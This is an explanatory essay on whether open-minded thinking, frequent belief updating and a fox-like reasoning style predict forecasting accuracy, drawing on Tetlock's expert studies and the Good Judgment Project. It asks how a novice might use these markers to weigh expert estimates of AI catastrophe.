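# Do open-minded thinking and belief updating predict forecasting accuracy, and can they show whom to trust on AI catastrophe?

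## The novice's problem, and how forecasts and thinking habits are measured

Forecasting researchers study how accurately people assign probabilities to future events and what accurate forecasters have in common. Psychologists have done most of this research, largely with questions about world politics. They have found that some people are consistently better than others, and that three habits may distinguish the better forecasters: looking for evidence against their own views, revising their estimates often and in small steps, and preferring to combine several explanations rather than rely on one big theory.

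This research may also bear on whom to believe about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale caused by advanced AI. Views and forecasts on artificial general intelligence remain far apart, according to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and informed people's estimates of the risk are no closer together. Suppose two researchers who both know the field disagree, with one putting the chance of catastrophe this century at 2% and the other at 40%. A novice, meaning someone who cannot assess the technical arguments, still has to decide how to vote or whether to change careers over it. Even averaging the two estimates means deciding that the researchers deserve equal weight.

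The usual way to decide whom to trust is to check who turned out to be right, but that mostly fails here. If the catastrophe happens, we learn who was right too late to use the answer. A safe century would be weak evidence against the researcher who put the risk at 40%, because she also thought safety was more likely than catastrophe. She gave a safe century 60% and her colleague gave it 98%, so by Bayes' theorem it would favour him by a factor of only about 1.6.

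Vague language makes the novice's problem worse. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions haven't come true can always say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Anyone who predicts a disaster without giving a date can easily use both excuses.

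So the novice needs a marker, an observable sign that usually goes with accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) make the case for markers when accuracy can't yet be checked, because an analyst is newly hired and has no track record, or because questions about climate change or disruptive technologies may not resolve for decades. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, goes further and treats open-minded thinking as a standard for choosing authorities. He argues that nobody has time to fully understand trade policy or immigration, so citizens have to rely on others and should look at how those people reached their conclusions. He considers an air of confidence a false signal of expertise. The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson have also proposed criteria for novices.

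All of this assumes that the markers work. Testing that assumption requires measuring people's thinking habits and scoring many of their forecasts.

### The three habits

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view, weigh it fairly and change one's mind when the evidence warrants it. The psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea from his 1985 book *Rationality and Intelligence*. He divides all thinking into search (for possible answers, evidence and goals) and inference from what the search finds. People go wrong by stopping the search too early or by searching mainly for support for the answer they already like.

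Baron cites an experiment in which Perkins and colleagues asked students to write down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money for public schools would improve teaching. Most students listed more arguments for their own side. When the experimenters pressed them to try harder on both sides, they added very few arguments for their own side but many for the other, so they had been able to find opposing arguments but had not looked for them. Baron also argues that confidence should depend on how much someone has searched and how strongly the results favored one side. More thinking is not always better, since searching takes time and effort that some questions don't justify.

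Researchers mostly measure AOT with a questionnaire. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) includes a seven-item version, which the largest forecasting study later adopted. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" and, with the scoring reversed, "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." All seven items concern how people in general should think, so a respondent can get a top score and still be dogmatic. Stanovich and Toplak, who have studied the concept for 25 years, make a related complaint in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) that the field relies on questionnaires when it would ideally measure performance.

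Updating became a marker through forecasting tournaments, where participants can change their estimates whenever they like and researchers can study each change. Atanasov and colleagues illustrate the measures with a question about whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. A forecaster starts at 25%, re-enters 25%, moves to 45%, and then drops to 9%. The re-entered 25% counts separately as a confirmation, so her update frequency is 3, the number of distinct forecasts including the first. Her update size is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point moves. A forecaster can be high on one measure and low on the other, since someone can revise constantly by a point or two, or once by fifty.

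The fox-like style takes its name from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who divided thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock borrowed the labels for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, a study of professional political experts. He used "hedgehogs" for people who apply one theory as widely as they can and "foxes" for those who combine many partial explanations. Later work measured the style much more crudely. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) summarised Berlin's distinction in a few lines and had forecasters place themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog, a single self-description that is weak evidence of how someone thinks.

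### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Most of the data on the three habits comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Barbara Mellers and Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Over four seasons of nine or ten months each, the tournament drew more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions.

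The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. In the first two years, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens, the average age was 36 and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. On a short test of the ability to override a tempting wrong answer, they scored about as well as students at MIT. Because the volunteers were clever and self-selected, correlations among them may not hold for the general public or for AI researchers. The project paid them a flat $150 or $250 a season regardless of accuracy, and they competed on leaderboards.

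IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. The organisers defined vague terms, so a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China meant at least 20 infections and five deaths. The 199 questions from the first two years stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109 days according to Mellers and colleagues, or 102 according to an earlier paper by the project. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) likewise puts ACE's horizons at a few weeks to several months. Claims about AI catastrophe often concern events decades away, and few are defined as precisely.

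*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran inside the tournament. Some participants were randomly assigned to a training module of about 45 minutes, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates when available, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 who argued and shared news articles on a website. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy.

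After the first year the researchers named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they were highly accurate across hundreds of questions, two years in a row. If luck had produced their first-year scores, they should have slipped back towards the average in the next season.

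Because the researchers assigned training and teams at random, they can say that these caused the improvement. The evidence on thinking habits is correlational, since nobody assigned people to be open-minded or to be foxes. That matters less than it might seem for a novice, who can use a habit to pick out accurate forecasters even if it doesn't cause their accuracy, as long as it correlates with accuracy among the people the novice is choosing between.

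Forecasters can also attach a rationale, a written explanation, to each probability. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use tournaments to test the quality of these explanations, because the tournament eventually scores the probability that accompanies each one. Rationales matter for the novice because public experts do write, but they rarely publish their questionnaire answers or a log of their revisions.

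### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, her score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, her score is (0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125. If she had said 90% instead, she would have scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't. The extra confidence would improve her score by about 0.1 if she was right and worsen it by about 0.5 if she was wrong.

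This version, with one squared term for each possible outcome, runs from 0 to 2. Other work uses only the term for the event itself, which for yes-or-no questions halves every score and gives a range from 0 to 1. Readers have to check which version a paper uses, and a paper may use both. Mellers and colleagues report scores on the 0-to-2 scale in their 2014 article, but use the 0-to-1 formula in a footnote that breaks the score into parts. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale and 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the first two years of ACE, the project's average forecaster scored 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale. Spreading probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.53, slightly worse than 0.5 because some questions had more than two possible answers.

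The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on their own expectations, by stating what they believe. Take someone who thinks an event 75% likely:

| What she states | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

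Her expected score gets worse if she states a probability higher or lower than the one she believes. If she believes p and states f, her expected score is 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²], and setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = p.

Questions in the tournament stayed open for weeks, so the project scored each forecaster every day, using her latest forecast until she changed it, and averaged the daily scores. Someone who says 60% for the first half of the time a question is open and 90% for the second half, on an event that then happens, averages 0.17. If she had stayed at 60%, she would have scored 0.32. Revising a forecast therefore directly improves her score if she moves it toward the actual outcome.

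Raw scores have another weakness: participants picked their own questions, and some were much harder than others, so people could look more accurate by skipping a hard one. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anybody by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, in line with how often such events had happened, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

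To deal with this, researchers standardise scores within each question. They subtract the question's average score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If an easy question has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a forecaster who scores 0.15 gets +1, which is worse than average. On a hard question with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.60 becomes −1, which is better than average, even though the raw score is four times larger. Standardised scores compare forecasters with others on the same questions, but don't measure how accurate anyone was in absolute terms.

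### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both improve a forecaster's Brier score. Calibration is how closely her stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance should happen. Discrimination (often called "resolution" in technical papers) is her ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

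Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. Anna gives every event a 20% chance. Ben gives 80 of the events a 5% chance, and 4 of those happen. He gives the other 20 an 80% chance, and 16 of those happen. Carla says 0% wherever Ben says 5%, and 100% wherever he says 80%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (0 to 1) | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
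| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Carla | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

On the 0-to-1 scale, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how variable the events are (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), which no forecaster can influence. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are uninformative because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Carla's forecasts are far more informative than Anna's, even though she is overconfident.

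The distinction matters because a modest, well-hedged manner is at best a sign of calibration, so a novice who rewards humility alone might end up trusting Anna. Forecasters in the tournament were well calibrated overall. They were mildly overconfident, most of all at the extreme: when they said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. Superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else, but Mellers and colleagues trace a large part of their lead to discrimination.

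### What a correlation is worth

Studies of thinking habits usually report a correlation, r, between a marker and accuracy. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Lower Brier scores are better, so a marker that predicts accuracy correlates negatively with them. Mellers and colleagues found r = −.10 for the AOT questionnaire and r = −.49 for the number of forecasts per question. The minus signs only reflect the direction of the scale, so it is simpler to drop them and give the correlations with accuracy as .10 and .49.

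Those figures mean little to most people, and the novice wants to know something more concrete anyway. Of two experts, is the one with more of the marker the better forecaster? Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) credit the statistician's answer to a 1994 paper by Dunlap. Draw two people at random, and assume that marker and accuracy jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that the person with more of the marker is also the more accurate is

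1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A statistics handout, East Carolina University's *CL*, applies this to the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at .40: if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

| Correlation r | 0 | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .49 | .70 | .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better forecaster | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 75% | 86% |

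The formula comes from geometry. If we subtract one person's marker score and accuracy from the other's, the two differences also correlate at r, and the marker identifies the right person whenever they have the same sign. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like the projections of a random arrow onto two lines that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The projections have opposite signs with probability θ/π, so they have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

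A novice who chooses between two forecasters by coin toss picks the better one 50% of the time. Using a marker with r = .10 raises that to 53%. A marker with r = .49 is useful, but the novice would still pick the worse forecaster one time in three.

These percentages describe a random pair of experts, but a novice may face two who differ sharply on the marker. Under the same assumptions, if one expert is two standard deviations above the other, the chance that she is the more accurate rises from 53% to about 56% when r = .10, and from 66% to about 79% when r = .49. A weak marker is therefore of little help even when the experts differ greatly on it. These percentages also don't determine how much extra weight her estimate deserves, because "more accurate" includes only slightly more accurate.

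The conversion also helps check whether the three habits are really one habit. In the data from Mellers and colleagues, AOT scores correlated at only .05 with the number of forecasts per question and at .09 with describing oneself as a fox. In a random pair of forecasters from that tournament, the one who scored as more open-minded was the more frequent forecaster about 52% of the time. Evidence for one of these habits is therefore very weak evidence for the others.

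## Long-run studies of experts: foxes and hedgehogs

The claim that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which reports about twenty years of scored predictions. Tetlock started the work after watching political advisers explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side seemed to learn from later events.

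He recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them about their own specialties and other fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, a radio interview. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same. The experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Most questions resolved within five years.

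By 2003 Tetlock had collected 82,361 predictions. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the total as about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each outcome's probability separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical methods. The crudest was random guessing, which commentators call the dart-throwing chimp. Other methods used base rates (how often each outcome had happened before) or assumed that a country's recent trend would continue. The most sophisticated were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity such as economic growth from its own past values and those of related quantities. A blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, gives the results on a composite score where higher is better and the average expert gets 0:

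| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolating the recent trend, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Extrapolating the recent trend, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Base rates of the forecast period itself, known only afterwards | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates of the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

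The average expert was barely more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than simple extrapolation. The best human forecasters explained about 20% of the variability in outcomes, compared with 47% for the best statistical models. This percentage is discrimination divided by the variability of the events. Ben, in the earlier example, would score 56%.

Experts forecasting outside their field, whom Tetlock called dilettantes, did about as well as specialists. Both groups beat undergraduates, who had only a one-page summary of the issues, as the economist John Kay notes. So knowing something about a subject helps a lot, but the benefit of learning more soon becomes much smaller.

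The experts were also too sure of themselves. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and 27% of their "sure things" did not, according to a review on the Iowa City Public Library's page for *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the 2017 edition, Tetlock called this overconfidence the major finding.

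### The fox–hedgehog scale

Tetlock then looked for what distinguished the better experts from the worse ones. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right politics made no significant difference. Style of reasoning correlated most strongly with accuracy.

He measured that style with a questionnaire of thirteen items, some of them from an existing scale of "need for closure", the desire for a definite answer. He then ran a factor analysis, a technique that finds which questions people tend to answer alike and treats each such group as a sign of one underlying trait. The items most closely tied to the trait get the largest weights. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* lists all thirteen with their weights rescaled to whole points, including these:

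| Agreeing with this | Points (positive means fox) |
|---|---|
| Placing oneself at the fox end of Berlin's distinction | +7 |
| "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways" | −6 |
| "We are closer than many think to achieving parsimonious explanations of politics" | −5 |
| Being eager to hear a different opinion even after deciding | +5 |
| Politics is "more cloudlike than clocklike", meaning inherently unpredictable | +4 |
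| "Having clear rules and order at work is essential for success" | −2 |

In the blog's version, disagreeing with an item reverses its sign, so totals run from −54 (pure hedgehog) to +54 (pure fox). Berlin's distinction has the largest weight but makes up only 7 of the 54 points, so this measure is much fuller than the single self-rating the Good Judgment Project later used.

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. Their lead held for both short-range and long-range questions, and among both specialists and dilettantes. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs did worse mainly because they predicted too much change, in either direction. Foxes more often expected the status quo or a modest shift. Hedgehogs also gave more forecasts of 0% or 100%, and their boldest forecasts were wrong more often than right.

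Among foxes, specialists forecast more accurately than dilettantes, but hedgehogs did worse in their own field than outside it, and their long-range forecasts in their own field were especially weak. LeCompte reports two possible explanations: a rigid theory produces larger errors the further ahead someone projects it, and people who know more may become less flexible. Hedgehogs may also use what they know to argue better for what they already believe. Deep knowledge of a subject is normally a reason for a novice to trust someone, but here it was a reason only if the person was also a fox.

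Famous experts were not more accurate either. Tetlock found that experts with more media exposure were more overconfident, and that journalists tended to prefer decisive hedgehogs to foxes who qualified everything. In Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe foxes as sprinkling their explanations with "although", "but" and "however". It is safer to conclude that fame is no evidence of accuracy than that more famous experts make worse forecasts, as Kay does. Kay's conclusion is too strong because the correlation between fame and accuracy was only mildly negative, and Overcoming Bias lists fame among the background factors that did not reach statistical significance.

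### What experts did when they were wrong

Tetlock went back to the experts after the outcomes were known. Many whose forecasts had failed still thought that their understanding of politics was sound, and he catalogued seven ways in which they defended it:

- The conditions for the forecast were never met, so the test was unfair.
- An outside shock that nobody could have foreseen intervened.
- The predicted event almost happened.
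- The event will still happen, and only the timing was wrong.
- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable anyway.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was just bad luck.

Tetlock's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, gives examples of several of these from after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, some supporters of the war asked for patience or suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria. Others admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said that doing so had been prudent.

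Any of these defences can be true in a given case, but experts applied them unevenly, which is a reason to be suspicious. In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, recounts that those who were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time. Experts who had been wrong often said that they had almost been right, because the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism. Experts who had been right very rarely admitted that, for the same reason, they had almost been wrong. Both foxes and hedgehogs made excuses, but hedgehogs relied on them more.

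Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much they should, provided that each expert states beforehand how likely an outcome is under her own view and under a rival's. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and gives an event a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to 50%, because 0.8 × 0.2 for her view equals 0.2 × 0.8 for her rival's. If it doesn't happen, her confidence should rise to about 94%.

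After a failed forecast, hedgehogs made only 19% of the prescribed change and foxes made 59%. After a successful one, hedgehogs made 80% of it and foxes 60%. In the example, the results would be:

| | Prescribed by Bayes' theorem | Hedgehog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after a failed forecast | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| Confidence after a successful forecast | 94% | 91% | 88% |

Foxes updated their beliefs too little, but by about the same fraction of the warranted amount after successes as after failures. Hedgehogs made most of the warranted update after a success but little of it after a failure, so one success and one comparable failure would leave them more confident than before. In some exercises they even became more confident after being wrong. They also had a stronger hindsight bias than foxes, remembering their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

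Open-mindedness could also make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios of how the future might unfold, which should have made hedgehogs think more like foxes. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their views, but foxes took them seriously and became less accurate. Imagining each scenario made it seem more likely, so the probabilities foxes gave to competing possibilities added up to well over 100%.

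### Criticisms

Caplan objects that Tetlock's questions made experts look worse than they are. He pointed out on Econlib (2005) that, by the book's own account, Tetlock left out "dumb questions" that would have annoyed the experts. Experts would have done best on those questions. On Econlib (2007), Caplan summed up the questions Tetlock did ask as "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". They were easy for chimps, meaning random guessers, because Tetlock supplied a short list of sensible answers, so even a random guess couldn't be absurd.

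Caplan seems right, and the undergraduates' poor results support him. Tetlock himself now rejects the popular reading that experts are no better than chimps. But Caplan's objection has little bearing on the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because both groups faced the same kinds of questions with the same preset answer options.

The scale itself is easier to criticize. Its items mix how people see themselves, how they like to work and what they believe about politics. Someone who agrees that politics is unpredictable will naturally avoid extreme forecasts, so part of the correlation may come from that belief and not from a habit of thought. The thirteen items also may not measure a single trait. In large samples of the Swiss population, fox-like and hedgehog-like answers formed two separate dimensions, so a person could score high on both. Political experts may differ from the general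 public, though. Tetlock can also reply that hedgehogs came from every ideological camp, so the scale probably did not just pick out one mistaken doctrine.

The fox-hedgehog scale also overlaps with extremism. Moderates generally forecast better than extremists, and the worst forecasters were hedgehogs with extreme views. Extremism made little difference among foxes. In *Book review* (2006), Bayesian Investor asks whether accuracy keeps improving up to the fox end of the scale or declines among the most fox-like. The scenario exercises give some reason to suspect a decline.

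Defenders of hedgehogs also complain that the scoring rewards caution. If most things stay the same, a forecaster can do well by predicting little change and avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100%, while each miss badly hurts a bold forecaster's score. In response, Tetlock gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and gave partial credit when forecasters said that an event had nearly happened. Hedgehogs caught up only when he made the partial credit implausibly large.

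The foxes' better discrimination is a stronger answer, because caution alone can't produce it. None of this settles whether hedgehogs' occasional correct bold predictions are worth their many errors when the event is rare and enormous.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Almost nobody has scored forecasts over the time horizons that matter most for AI catastrophe. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to score and few came with probabilities.

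As a sideline to his main study, Tetlock asked a few experts in 1988 and 1997 for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power after at least one verified test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession. The others were highly educated generalists.

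The researchers compared the experts' Brier scores, here on the 0-to-1 scale, with a benchmark that used the average rate of change as its forecast for every country. The benchmark had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated that rate from the outcomes themselves.

| | Specialists | Generalists | Average rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
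| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders and secession, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders and secession, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists but had no advantage on border changes. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Although specialists have a professional interest in treating their subject as urgent, they were wrong 23% of the time when they gave a country more than a 50% chance, against 45% for generalists. On borders, specialists gave a probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the generalists'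 41%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped more with forecasts about nuclear weapons than with forecasts about borders because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that change borders. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

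Nuclear specialists' forecasts were also more consistent across time periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer, and the specialists came closest to this formula. Still, a simple average of everyone's forecasts beat most individuals, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

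This evidence is thin because only three countries changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's tests were a response to India's, so the specialists' advantage depends on very few independent events. The researchers also chose topics on which long-range forecasting had a fair chance of working, and the experts spent about a minute on each country. The study therefore provides some evidence that specialists can forecast 25 years ahead on favourable topics. It can't test whether foxes can forecast further ahead than hedgehogs, because the researchers had no measure of which experts were which.

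The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the closest this study comes to a forecast of catastrophe. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better than those who thought it fragile. But Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73 (lower is better). With only one outcome to observe, we can't tell whether the specialists judged the risk well or the world was lucky.

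The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for longer periods, about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, so knowing who had been more accurate so far would not help anyone choose between those estimates.

The researchers recommend a logarithmic score for cataclysms, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose one person gives a nuclear war a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and the war happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, which makes them look about equally wrong. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 2.3, so the person who gave it 1% is penalised twice as much.

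## Questionnaires: does scoring high on open-mindedness predict accuracy?

Tetlock's fox–hedgehog scale mixed habits of thought with beliefs about politics. The AOT questionnaire avoids that problem because its seven items don't mention politics or any other subject. One reverse-scored item, for example, is "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions". Baron took the items from a much longer scale that researchers had used with students, choosing those he judged to suit the general public and fit his theory.

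The items are only about how people should think, so a high score can predict accuracy only if people who endorse good standards also tend to follow them.

### Open-mindedness and the search for information

Haran and colleagues tested this in three online studies. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents each. They compared AOT with three other traits that might make people persist with a problem: need for cognition (enjoying mental effort), grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and maximizing (holding out for the best option).

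In the first study, 183 people saw a few dozen objects on a screen for four seconds, for example 47 balls in four colours. They could look again as often as they liked, with the objects rearranged each time. They then had to say which type was most common and give a range they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. They looked 5.7 times on average and picked the right type 72% of the time, but their ranges contained the true total only 52% of the time.

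AOT was the only one of the four traits that predicted both how often people looked and how well they did. The regressions imply correlations of about .25 with the number of looks, .18 with picking the right type and .28 with giving ranges that contained the true total. When the researchers controlled for the number of looks, AOT no longer predicted who picked the right type, and its link with giving ranges that contained the total weakened. So more open-minded participants seem to have done better largely because they looked more.

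The second study tested this by having another 220 people do the same tasks, but with two, five or eight looks assigned at random instead of chosen. People with five looks picked the right type more often than people with two (72% against 61%), and eight looks were no better than five. AOT no longer predicted accuracy, which supports the idea that its benefit in the first study came from the extra looks. Because people had no strong prior opinions about how many balls were on the screen, the study couldn't test the other half of AOT, which is giving fair weight to evidence against one's own view.

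In the third study, which was closer to real forecasting, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an undisclosed past season. Before each prediction, they could request up to ten facts, one at a time, such as a team's record or its injured players. On average, they requested only two facts per game and got 5.65 of the ten games right. Their average confidence was 71%, so they were clearly overconfident.

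People with higher AOT scores again gathered more information (a correlation of about .23). They also made more correct predictions in the six games that the team with the better record won (about .21). The other four games were upsets, in which the facts favored the losing team. In those games, people who had requested more facts did much worse (−.50), and people with higher AOT scores did slightly worse, although the latter result narrowly missed statistical significance (−.13, p = .07).

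Haran and colleagues analysed the upsets separately from the other games, but a forecaster can't know in advance which games will be upsets. Across all ten games, open-minded people's advantage was almost certainly smaller than .21. Four upsets in ten games is normal for the league.

These studies give a plausible reason why AOT would help forecasters. Open-minded people search longer for evidence, and searching longer usually helps. But it helps only if the available evidence supports the right answer. A novice who can't assess the arguments about AI catastrophe also can't tell whether the evidence that is easiest to find is misleading.

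### Thinking styles in the forecasting tournament

The main test with real forecasts comes from the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts, on a total of 199 questions. These forecasters had completed the AOT questionnaire, the fox–hedgehog question, an 11-item scale of need for closure, and tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

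| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Intelligence | .22 |
| Political knowledge | .22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | .17 |
| AOT | .10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | .09 |
| Low need for closure | .03 |

Intelligence here combines scores from a test of completing visual patterns and two tests of resisting a tempting wrong answer. If you picked the more intelligent of two random forecasters, you would get the more accurate one about 57% of the time, compared with 53% if you picked the more open-minded one. Neither trait helps much, though intelligence explains about 5% of the differences in accuracy and open-mindedness only about 1%. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy far better than any trait, with a correlation of .49.

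Mellers and colleagues report that AOT was the only one of the three thinking-style measures with a significant relationship to accuracy, but the fox–hedgehog question had almost the same correlation. That correlation, .09, should be significant among 743 people (p ≈ .01) unless about a third of them skipped the question. The paper also describes the fox–hedgehog measure as a single question with five possible answers, but lists scores from 1.9 to 6. The fox–hedgehog result is therefore too uncertain to show that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, or that AOT is the better predictor of accuracy.

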